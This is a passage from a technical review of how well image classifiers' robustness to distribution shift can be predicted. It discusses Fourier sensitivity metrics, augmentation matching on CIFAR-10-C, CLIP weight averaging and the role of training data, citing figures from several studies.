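For this network, the selector mostly chose the more accurate kind of training on 13 of the 15 corruptions, although the two kinds were less than a point apart on glass blur and pixelation. It was wrong on frost, and on JPEG compression it chose AugMix for every batch even though noise training was 2.2 points more accurate. Diffenderfer and colleagues acknowledge both errors and note that the better kind of training for impulse noise and glass blur depends on how many weights they have pruned, which a comparison of image spectra cannot take into account.

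In an ensemble of two networks, selection uses only one network to classify each batch, so any gain over the better network comes from selection alone. For ResNet-18s with about 80% of their weights removed by learning-rate rewinding, the AugMix network averaged 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and the noise-trained one 86.4%. Selecting between them gave 90.9%, and averaging their predictions gave 89.7%. The advantage of selection is much smaller in larger ensembles. With six such networks, selection gave 92.0% and averaging all six gave 91.9%, although selection needed only half the computation. Selection was also easier in this test because every batch contained only one type of corruption.

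### What the theory proves

Diffenderfer and colleagues also prove a bound that links matching to robustness. They define a network's robustness as the average distance from a test image to the nearest image that the network misclassifies. The theorem bounds the difference between this quantity on corrupted images and on augmented training images by the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, calculated within each class and averaged over classes. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the images of one set must be moved to turn it into the other.

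The proof uses the fact that moving an image by some distance changes its distance to the nearest misclassified image by at most the same amount. Moving a whole set of images therefore cannot change their average distance to the nearest misclassified image by more than the average movement.

The theorem shows that a good selector lowers the upper limit on how much robustness can be lost. This does not establish the researchers' conclusion that an ensemble with a suitable selector is "provably better than using a single classifier", because a network with a higher limit may still lose less in practice. The theorem also concerns distances between whole images, while the selector compares power spectra. Fog and fog noise have the same average strength at every frequency but look different, so similar power spectra do not guarantee that the images themselves are close.

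The bound is still useful for the prediction claim because it applies to every network. If the augmented and corrupted images are close enough, each network is about as robust on one set as on the other. Anything that predicts performance on the augmented images will also predict performance on the corrupted ones.

### The 2022 test of prediction

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues trained the pruned CIFAR-10 networks of the previous section in three ways: without augmentation, with AugMix and with Gaussian noise. They fitted and averaged the lines as before, except that each line now covered all the pruning methods. If each combination contributes one network, each line covers about 50 networks, and the R² expected by chance is only about 0.02. The table shows the R² of ID accuracy and of amplitude HFF under each kind of training.

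| Shift | ID accuracy: none | ID accuracy: AugMix | ID accuracy: noise | Amplitude HFF: none | Amplitude HFF: AugMix | Amplitude HFF: noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Brightness | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Fog | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
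| Snow | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Defocus blur | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Zoom blur | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Glass blur | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Pixelation | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
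| JPEG compression | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Shot noise | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Impulse noise | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The prediction claim is based on the blur and noise rows. AugMix raised the R² of ID accuracy on defocus blur from 0.34 to 0.98, and noise training raised it on Gaussian noise from 0.23 to 0.94. Amplitude HFF also rose in both cases.

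Noise training also corrected the reversed slopes that made the metrics misleading on noise. Without augmentation, the slope of Gaussian-noise accuracy against ID accuracy was −1.11, so networks that were more accurate on ordinary images tended to be less accurate on noisy ones. With noise training, it was +0.88. The slope for amplitude HFF went from +5.63 to −5.74, so smoother networks now tended to be more accurate, as the researchers had originally expected.

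A poor match can also make prediction worse. Noise training lowered the R² of ID accuracy as a predictor of accuracy on contrast from 0.87 to 0.54, and on fog from 0.87 to 0.65. It also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on both corruptions, as it did for the Wide-ResNet in the 2019 study.

### Testing the prediction claim

The main weakness of this evidence is that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues judged the match from plots of the test shifts' spectra, without calculating a distance between those shifts and the augmented training images. It would be circular to infer that AugMix matches defocus blur from its good performance on defocus blur.

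Frequency-band labels also vary between papers. Their plots place blur and elastic distortion in the middle band, while *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) treats Gaussian blur as high-frequency and elastic distortion as a mixture of low and high. The spectrum of the difference between two images also doesn't show whether detail was added or removed. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, yet both can produce a difference image with a lot of energy at high frequencies.

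The 2021 selector allows a better test, because its distance did not depend on how well any metric predicted accuracy. If the prediction claim is right, ID accuracy should predict OOD accuracy better under the training scheme that the selector favours for a corruption than under the other scheme. This is true for 12 of the 15 corruptions, both for ID accuracy and for amplitude HFF as the predictor. The exceptions are frost, pixelation and JPEG compression. JPEG is a serious miss, because the selector always favoured AugMix over noise training, although the R² of ID accuracy was 0.35 for AugMix and 0.85 for noise training.

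A simpler measure, the unpruned ResNet-18's accuracy on each corruption, better predicts which training scheme gives ID accuracy the higher R². The scheme with the higher ResNet-18 accuracy also gave the higher R² for 14 of the 15 corruptions, all except pixelation.

The size of the accuracy loss is even more informative. Among AugMix-trained networks, ResNet-18 lost less than 6 points of accuracy on nine corruptions relative to the original images, and the R² of ID accuracy was at least 0.88 on all nine. On the other six it lost more than 6 points, and R² was at most 0.45. The rank correlation between the accuracy lost and R² is about −0.95 for AugMix training, −0.90 for noise training and −0.73 without augmentation. The pattern is clear, although these figures combine losses for a single architecture with R² values averaged over three, and the 15 corruptions are not independent.

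This explains the cases that the frequency bands do not. JPEG compression and glass blur are both mid-frequency shifts. After noise training, ResNet-18 lost only 4 points on JPEG compression, and the R² for that corruption was correspondingly high. On glass blur it lost 13 to 15 points even after augmentation, and its accuracy was hard to predict under every scheme.

Small losses and high R² probably go together because test images that closely match the training data in frequency content are nearly in-distribution. If every network loses about a point, their ranking on the shifted images will be almost the same as on the original ones.

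A severe shift can still be predictable. Without augmentation, ResNet-18 lost 17 points of accuracy on the contrast shift, but ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy with an R² of 0.87. This is consistent with the toy calculation of Miller and colleagues, described earlier, in which a shift that weakens the signal for all classifiers in the same proportion keeps them on a line.

### What the Fourier metrics add after augmentation

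If a matched shift is nearly in-distribution, the Fourier metrics should add little to ID accuracy as a predictor of accuracy on that shift. The results in the table are consistent with this. With AugMix or noise training, ID accuracy reached an R² of at least 0.80 in 18 cases, and in all of them its R² was 0.02 to 0.19 higher than that of amplitude HFF.

The slope check from the previous section gives the same result. For AugMix-trained networks, the brightness slopes give a constant of about −6.5, which predicts HFF slopes of −6.4 on defocus blur, −8.2 on contrast and −4.8 on elastic distortion. The published slopes match these predictions to one decimal place.

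The smoothness metrics look more useful where the match is poor. Among noise-trained networks, within-class pixel HFF predicted accuracy on all four blurs better than ID accuracy did, with R² values of 0.72 against 0.60 on defocus blur and 0.67 against 0.53 on motion blur. It also did better on fog (0.72 against 0.65). These differences are modest and would still have to be checked on networks that were not used in the fit. But they occur on shifts where ID accuracy leaves a lot of the variation unexplained, so a user would need a better predictor.

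Phase HFF seemed to contain some independent information among the networks pruned at initialisation, but after AugMix or noise training its R² was no higher than 0.18 on any of the 16 shifts. The Jacobian norm was also weak, with a maximum R² of 0.44.

### Similarity in a feature space

Power spectra may be the wrong way to measure similarity. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, compared augmentations with corruptions by their effects on a network's features. They ran 100 CIFAR-10 images through a trained Wide-ResNet before and after altering them, and used the average change in its last hidden layer to represent each augmentation or corruption as a point in feature space. Their minimal sample distance is the distance from the average point for a corruption to the nearest of 100,000 random samples of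 an augmentation scheme.

Like the selector, this measure uses the nearest sample, because the training and test distributions don't have to be alike as long as training includes a few similar images. In a small experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise.

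They then tested 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine simple operations. On 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the rank correlation between the distance and the trained network's error was above 0.6. None of the schemes contained the corruptions, but some came close to them. For example, superimposed shifted copies of an image look like motion blur, and schemes that included sideways shifts did better on motion blur.

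The measure also accounts for glass blur better than the corruption's name or frequency band does. Glass blur moves pixels around at random, so it acts more like noise than like blur. Patch Gaussian, an augmentation that adds noise to square patches of an image, was close to glass blur in feature space and reduced the error on it. The 2021 selector likewise sent every glass-blur batch to the noise-trained networks.

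This measure also works poorly on low-frequency corruptions. It correlated poorly with error on brightness, possibly because brightness varies so much between ordinary images, and it did not predict how well AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations, would do on fog. Together with the fog-noise experiment, these results suggest that similarity predicts performance more reliably for high-frequency corruptions than for low-frequency ones.

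If augmentations work because they resemble the test corruptions, they should help less against corruptions chosen to be different. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and selected the ten furthest from the existing benchmark in feature space, keeping the average difficulty the same for a network with default training. On CIFAR-10, that network's error was about 27% on both sets. Error with AugMix rose from 11.1% on the old corruptions to 16.0% on the new ones, and error with Patch Gaussian rose from 17.0% to 23.8%. Some of the benefit therefore came from resemblance to the benchmark, but both augmentations still beat default training.

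Broader augmentations generally kept more of their benefit. This agrees with the 2019 study, in which AutoAugment had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (86%, compared with 83% for noise training and 77% for ordinary training). Even with its brightness and contrast operations removed, AutoAugment improved accuracy on the contrast corruption from 82.3% to 95.3%. A varied scheme is more likely to produce some images that resemble an unknown corruption.

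### When the test shift is already in the training data

Researchers increasingly treat overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions as an experimental flaw. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), on detecting faulty arrangements of objects in photographs, describes two versions of a classifier. One version's augmentations included zooming out and changing the brightness, which were also the test shifts. Because this overlap alone could have made that version robust, the researchers based their conclusions about robustness on the other version, which had no such augmentations.

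Corrupted images are harder to remove from a training set collected from the web than an augmentation is. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for networks trained on collections such as LAION, a set of hundreds of millions of web images. They searched LAION and easily found images that resembled the corruptions. They also measured the FID, a standard distance between two image collections based on a network's features, and found it was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and their own benchmark of six artificial distortions, such as mosaics and glitches.

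The search is the strongest part of this evidence. The FID depends on the network that supplies the features, which in this case was trained on web images. Li and colleagues also point out that current models do worse on their benchmark than on ImageNet-C, but a corruption can be hard simply because it destroys information, even if it is familiar. Even so, their argument makes it hard to test the prediction claim on large pretrained networks, because the match between training and test data then depends on a huge web collection, and researchers cannot vary it by switching a single augmentation on or off.

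## ImageNet models, from standard networks to CLIP

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also tested their metrics on 66 ImageNet classifiers, half of them versions of CLIP. The metrics predicted OOD accuracy better here than on the pruned CIFAR-10 networks. Amplitude CD predicted it for almost every group of models and kind of shift, but amplitude HFF predicted it well among the CLIP models and hardly at all among the others.

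The evidence that CLIP's robustness comes from low sensitivity to amplitude and phase is weaker than the high R² values suggest. The CLIP models are closely related to one another, and other researchers have traced CLIP's robustness to its training data.

### The 66 models

Twenty-eight of the classifiers are standard convolutional networks from Torchvision, a library of pretrained models. They range from AlexNet, an early and fairly inaccurate design, to large ResNets and DenseNets. Another five are ResNet-50s trained to resist corruptions, taken from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Three of these were trained with Stylized-ImageNet, which contains photographs repainted in the styles of paintings. One was trained with AugMix, and one with DeepAugment, which distorts photographs by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network.

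The other 33 are CLIP models. CLIP has one network that encodes images and another that encodes text. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar codes. In zero-shot classification, CLIP compares a photograph with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and chooses the closest, without any training on ImageNet labels. Developers can also fine-tune CLIP by continuing its training on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

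The 33 models come from only three CLIP vision transformers, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. For each one, the researchers averaged the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned versions in eleven proportions.

### Why averaging the weights keeps CLIP robust

Fine-tuning on ImageNet raises CLIP's accuracy there but usually lowers it on shifted images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a way to avoid most of this drop with little computation. They average the zero-shot weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ to get a network with weights (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, where α is between 0 and 1. The table gives accuracies in per cent for a ViT-L/14 with 336 × 336 pixel inputs.

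| Version | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot (α = 0) | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
| Averaged (α = 0.5) | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 |
| Fine-tuned (α = 1) | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |

The averaged network beat both of the others on all six test sets.

The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. The scores depend linearly on that layer's weights, so averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks gives the same scores as averaging the two networks' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two networks tend to make different mistakes. They also found that the fine-tuned network had the larger margin between its two highest scores on ImageNet, while the zero-shot network had the larger margin on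 most shifted sets. So the network that is more likely to be right usually has more influence on the average. Suppose the zero-shot network scores a sketch of a lemon 9 for "lemon" and 5 for "tennis ball", and the fine-tuned network scores it 6 and 7. The averages are 7.5 and 6, so the averaged network answers "lemon".

This argument no longer holds exactly when fine-tuning changes every layer. Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a network no better than an untrained one. But the zero-shot and fine-tuned models share a starting point, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Other researchers had found similar low-error lines between networks fine-tuned from the same starting point. Wortsman and colleagues leave open why accuracy on shifted images should also stay high along such a line.

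ID accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on shifted images within such a family of models. In the table, the averaged and fine-tuned versions differ by 0.6 points on ImageNet but by about 8 points on average over the five shifted sets. Across the three versions, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average shifted accuracy is about −0.04. Even with ordinary fine-tuning of a ViT-B/16, two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other gave accuracies up to 8 points apart on shifted images. A label-free metric that could distinguish such models would be useful.

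### R² by model group

The 20 shifts in the ImageNet study are the five natural ones in the table above and the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. As on CIFAR-10, each fit uses one predictor. The table gives R² for all 66 models, for the 33 CLIP models, and for the 33 others.

| Shift | ID accuracy: all | ID accuracy: CLIP | ID accuracy: others | Amplitude HFF: all | Amplitude HFF: CLIP | Amplitude HFF: others | Amplitude CD: all | Amplitude CD: CLIP | Amplitude CD: others |
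| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| ObjectNet | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
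| Contrast | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Defocus blur | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Across all 66 models, amplitude CD had a higher R² than ID accuracy on 17 of the 20 shifts. The exceptions were ImageNetV2, brightness and JPEG compression, where ID accuracy had an R² of at least 0.85. The R² of amplitude CD was at least 0.74 on every shift, while that of ID accuracy was as low as 0.36.

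Within the CLIP group, amplitude HFF predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did on 15 shifts, reaching 0.95 against 0.60 on the contrast shift. The phase metrics were stronger on some natural shifts, with phase HFF reaching 0.97 on ImageNet-A. All these relationships had the expected signs, so CLIP models with smoother predictions and later label changes were more accurate.

### Why HFF and CD disagree outside CLIP

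Among the 33 other networks, R² was at most 0.14 on every shift for amplitude HFF, but between 0.67 and 0.93 for amplitude CD on every shift except ImageNet-A. Both metrics use the same predictions on the same images, so the difference must come from how they score those predictions.

The most likely cause is confidence, which could also explain the contradictory phase scores. If the more accurate networks are also more confident, they keep their labels for longer, which lowers their amplitude HFF, but change them more sharply, which raises it. The two effects could roughly cancel out.

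The other HFF scores fit this explanation. Between-class pixel HFF, which should rise with confidence, correlated positively with accuracy on all 20 shifts, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.81 on all but ImageNet-A. The unexpected sign of phase HFF, described earlier for eight test sets, holds on all 20 shifts. The rescaling test suggested for the phase metrics would also apply here, but Fridovich-Keil and colleagues do not report one.

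HFF is therefore a poor choice for comparing networks of different designs. CD is safer, and its predictions are easier to interpret. For Gaussian noise, the slope for CD among the non-CLIP networks was 0.07 on the probit scale per extra image. If one network has 30% accuracy on noisy images and another keeps its label for ten images longer, the fitted line predicts about 57% accuracy for the second.

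Outside the CLIP group, no predictor of accuracy on ImageNet-A has an R² above 0.29. The set contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on it bends near the level of a ResNet-50, and a straight line fits badly.

### What amplitude CD adds to ID accuracy

The CIFAR-10 results left it unclear whether any Fourier metric adds information to ID accuracy. The ImageNet results partly resolve this. Among the non-CLIP networks, amplitude CD had an R² of 0.93 on Gaussian noise, compared with 0.65 for ID accuracy. A metric with no additional information about OOD accuracy could not have a higher R² than ID accuracy, and with 33 networks, a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance. Amplitude CD therefore seems to contain information about these networks' OOD accuracy that ID accuracy does not.

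Much of that information may concern only the five networks from RobustBench. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that the non-CLIP networks that stray from the usual trend are almost always these five. On pixelation and Gaussian noise, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well for many of the standard networks but clearly fails for these five, while amplitude CD predicts it as well for them as for the rest.

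The five robust networks are all ResNet-50s, and three are variants of one training method. That method replaces the textures of photographs, and swapping amplitudes between images also changes texture and contrast. The training could therefore both improve a network's score on amplitude paths and make it more resistant to corruptions. The result is still useful because the standard networks include an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, and amplitude CD distinguishes it from the robust ones. But five networks with one architecture are limited evidence that the metric will work on other unusual models.

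### Gaussian noise

The success on noise is surprising because amplitude CD had an R² of only 0.12 on Gaussian noise among traditionally pruned CIFAR-10 networks. One difference is that the ImageNet amplitude paths alter all image frequencies, while the CIFAR-10 paths miss most of the noise band.

This is probably not the main reason. Phase paths on ImageNet alter only about 4% of the Fourier coefficients, all at low frequencies, and phase CD still had an R² of 0.72 on Gaussian noise among the non-CLIP networks.

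The range of models seems more important. The pruned CIFAR-10 networks in each fit shared an architecture and had similar ID accuracies, while the ImageNet group runs from AlexNet to networks designed years later. Any measure related to general quality is more likely to predict OOD accuracy across such a wide range. ID accuracy was also a better predictor here, at 0.65 compared with 0.16 among the traditionally pruned networks. Repeating the ImageNet measurements with amplitude paths limited to the lowest 40% of frequencies, as on CIFAR-10, would show how much the wider frequency coverage contributes.

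### Is CLIP robust because it is less sensitive to amplitude and phase?

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues offer lower sensitivity as a hypothesis and describe their experiments as correlational. Three features of the data make this hypothesis hard to test.

**The 33 CLIP models are not independent cases, because they lie on three curves.** α alone sets a model's position on each curve. As α rises, the network moves steadily from its zero-shot state to its fine-tuned state, and nearly all of its properties change. A property unrelated to robustness could therefore correlate strongly with OOD accuracy because both vary smoothly with α.

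The Jacobian norm shows that this is a real danger. Its R² was never above 0.05 among the non-CLIP networks, but it ranged from 0.38 to 0.75 among the CLIP models and was higher than that of ID accuracy on seven shifts. The norm's slopes round to zero, but their signs indicate that models with a larger norm were more accurate on shifted images. This is the reverse of what the norm's advocates expect, and it would be odd to conclude that CLIP is robust because tiny changes to an image affect it more.

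A stricter test would compute R² separately along each of the three curves, then fit a line on two architectures and predict the third.

**Pooling two distinct groups can by itself produce a high R².** CLIP models are much more accurate than the other models on sets such as ImageNet-A, so any quantity that also differs between the two groups will correlate with accuracy across the 66 models. If two equal-sized groups were four within-group standard deviations apart on both the metric and accuracy, the pooled R² would be 0.64 even if the metric didn't correlate with accuracy within either group. On ImageNet-A, amplitude CD has a pooled R² of 0.74, but its R² among the non-CLIP models is only 0.15.

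The pooled fits suggest that CLIP models have a higher amplitude CD on average, since the metric could hardly fit both groups otherwise. The hypothesis predicts this, but every CLIP model in the study is a transformer and every other model is convolutional, so either the training or the architecture could have produced the difference in sensitivity.

**At the same sensitivity, accuracy differs between the two groups.** On Gaussian noise, the slope of accuracy against amplitude CD was 0.02 for CLIP models and 0.07 for the others. On contrast, the slopes were 0.02 and 0.05. If robustness came from low sensitivity to amplitude, a similar gain in CD should bring a similar gain in accuracy in both groups. The difference might have other causes, such as CD approaching its maximum of 100 for the best models, but a line fitted to one group would give poor forecasts for the other.

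### Training data as the explanation

CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in the size and variety of its training set, its use of captions, and its training objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, varied these factors one at a time and concluded that the variety of the training images accounts for nearly all CLIP's effective robustness.

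To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on these photographs with the captions, as CLIP is trained, and another with ordinary class labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP models.

They then kept the varied images and removed nearly all the language. They took a vision transformer trained without text on about 15 million Flickr images, and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million of them whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions. Its effective robustness was also similar to CLIP's.

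Other explanations for CLIP's effective robustness did no better. Changing the wording of the captions used for classification had no more effect than mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness. Model size alone isn't the cause either, since changing it moves a model along the line rather than off it.

These findings are compatible with the Fourier hypothesis. Varied training images might make a network less sensitive to amplitude and phase, which might in turn make it robust. The data would then be the underlying cause, and sensitivity an intermediate step. Fang and colleagues' models would be good for testing this, because some pairs share an architecture and differ only in their images or captions. If amplitude CD rises with the variety of the images and not with the captions, the data and Fourier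 explanations are compatible, but if it doesn't rise, the Fourier hypothesis has a serious problem.

### Has CLIP already seen the test images?

CLIP's web training data may help partly because it contains images much like those in the test sets. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified about 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in its training data but only 35% of those without a similar training image.

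They then removed 8.3 million of about 200 million training images, so that the remaining ones were no more similar to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet's own training images are, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A standard classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so near-copies of the test images account for little of CLIP's advantage.

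The experiment removed the sketches closest to the test images but left many others in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) went further and used classifiers to sort web images by style. It compared CLIP trained on about 57 million natural photographs, with no drawings or other renditions, with CLIP trained on an equally large ordinary sample. The model trained only on photographs generalised much less well to renditions, and the gap persisted at every dataset size tested. An estimated 8% to 14% of the images in random samples of the web data were renditions.

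Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP benefits greatly from having seen sketches in general, even if it hasn't seen the particular sketch being tested. ImageNet-Sketch is therefore partly a test on a familiar style for a web-trained model. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, a corruption that resembled the augmented training images was hardly a shift at all.

### Which accuracy counts as in-distribution

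Another problem with comparing Fourier metrics to ID accuracy is that the study uses ImageNet accuracy as the ID accuracy of every model, even though zero-shot CLIP models are not trained on ImageNet.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of in-distribution test set can change which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on Flickr images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. When they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, the Flickr-trained models appeared more robust, but when they predicted it from accuracy on a test set made from the Flickr images, the ImageNet-trained models did.

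Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both accuracies at once. They apply the logit transform, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches accuracies near 0% and 100% much as the probit does, and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(OOD accuracy) = w₁ · logit(first ID accuracy) + w₂ · logit(second ID accuracy) + b.

A model's effective robustness is its distance above the plane fitted to 107 models trained on ImageNet, 15 million LAION images, or mixtures of the two.

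| Shifted set | R² with ImageNet accuracy only | R² with both ID accuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 |

The average effective robustness of the models trained only on LAION fell from about 6 points to 0. An extra predictor always raises R², but usually by less than this. The plane also predicted well for models outside the fit. For CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6.

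The weak predictive power of ID accuracy among the 66 models may therefore reflect the choice of test set more than the value of a Fourier metric. On ImageNet-R, amplitude CD explained 0.81 of the variation among those models, while ImageNet accuracy explained 0.40. Shi and colleagues studied different models, so the figures are not directly comparable, but in their experiment a second accuracy measurement closed a larger gap without any Fourier analysis.

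Two things still favour the Fourier metrics. First, Amplitude CD needs only ordinary ImageNet images, whereas Shi and colleagues' method needs a labelled test set that matches each model's training data, and OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. Second, their method left some robustness unexplained in weight-averaged models, and every model in the Fourier study's CLIP group is weight-averaged. Averaged models pretrained on LAION were 7.4 points above the plane on ImageNet-R and 10.2 points above it on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because it is unclear what the training distribution of an averaged model is.

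### Newer models and newer tests

No known study repeats the HFF and CD measurements on newer vision models. The closest recent work, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), evaluates CLIP and DINOv2, a family of models trained on images without captions, under changes such as JPEG compression. It uses DivergenceRadius and the cosine similarity between a model's outputs, neither of which requires labels. The CLIP models in that study include both ResNets and transformers, so computing amplitude CD on them would help to separate the effects of architecture and training.

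*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) gives some evidence that frequency matters inside CLIP. It finds that when CLIP models are fine-tuned on images altered to mislead them, their first layer becomes a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse structure and removes fine detail. The next part of the network attends to much the same regions whatever the image shows. These changes plausibly help the models resist small, deliberate disturbances. They are weaker evidence about the natural shifts on which ordinary CLIP does well, since CIFAR-10 networks trained on noise also came to rely on low frequencies and became less accurate on foggy images.

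The Fourier study's tests are also dated, since 15 of its 20 shifts come from ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web images. They evaluated 58 models on their LAION-C benchmark and on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 broad classes. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% even at the strongest settings, but on LAION-C it fell much more steeply as the corruptions grew stronger.

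To check that the distortions leave enough information to classify the images, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large transformer on them. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, which replace each tile of a picture with another picture of similar colour, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers. For web-trained models, comparing amplitude CD on ordinary images with accuracy on LAION-C would be a harder test of the metric than using ImageNet-C.

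Fridovich-Keil and colleagues speculate that low sensitivity to amplitude and phase makes CLIP "more attuned to human perceptions of semantic meaning". The LAION-C results bear on this idea. Li and colleagues asked 19 people to classify the benchmark's distorted images, and the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. But the models and the people did not tend to fail on the same images. Error consistency, which is 0 when two observers share mistakes no more often than chance and 1 when they err on exactly the same images, ranged from 0 to 0.4 between people and models. This is about the same as for older models, so the newer models' better accuracy has not come from seeing more as people do.

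## Other frequency measures, and tests with the architecture held fixed

The comparison of CLIP with other ImageNet models could not separate the effects of training from those of architecture. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, avoided this problem by collecting 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in how they were trained. They measured frequency sensitivity with filters and noise instead of paths. No single measure predicted accuracy on every kind of test, and some measures rose with accuracy for some kinds of training but fell with it for others.

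### Forty-eight networks with one design

Fifteen of the networks had adversarial training against attacks of increasing strength, and twelve used data augmentation. Ten used modern training recipes that combine many small improvements. Six learned their features without labels and then fitted only a final layer to the ImageNet classes. Three used Stylized-ImageNet, one kept random convolution filters, and one followed the original ResNet-50 recipe. None trained on outside data, which avoids the problem that web-trained models may have seen images like the test images.

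Gavrikov and Keuper sorted their tests into four groups and averaged each network's accuracy within each group.

| Group | Tests |
| --- | --- |
| In-distribution | ImageNet, ImageNetV2, and ImageNet with corrected labels |
| Robustness | ImageNet-C, a set of ten further corruptions, and ImageNet-A |
| Concepts | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet |
| Adversarial | ImageNet images with tiny changes computed to mislead the network being tested |

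They then computed rank correlations between each frequency measure and each group, and counted a correlation as zero if it was not statistically significant. They ran every test themselves with identical image processing, because published accuracies often come from incompatible set-ups.
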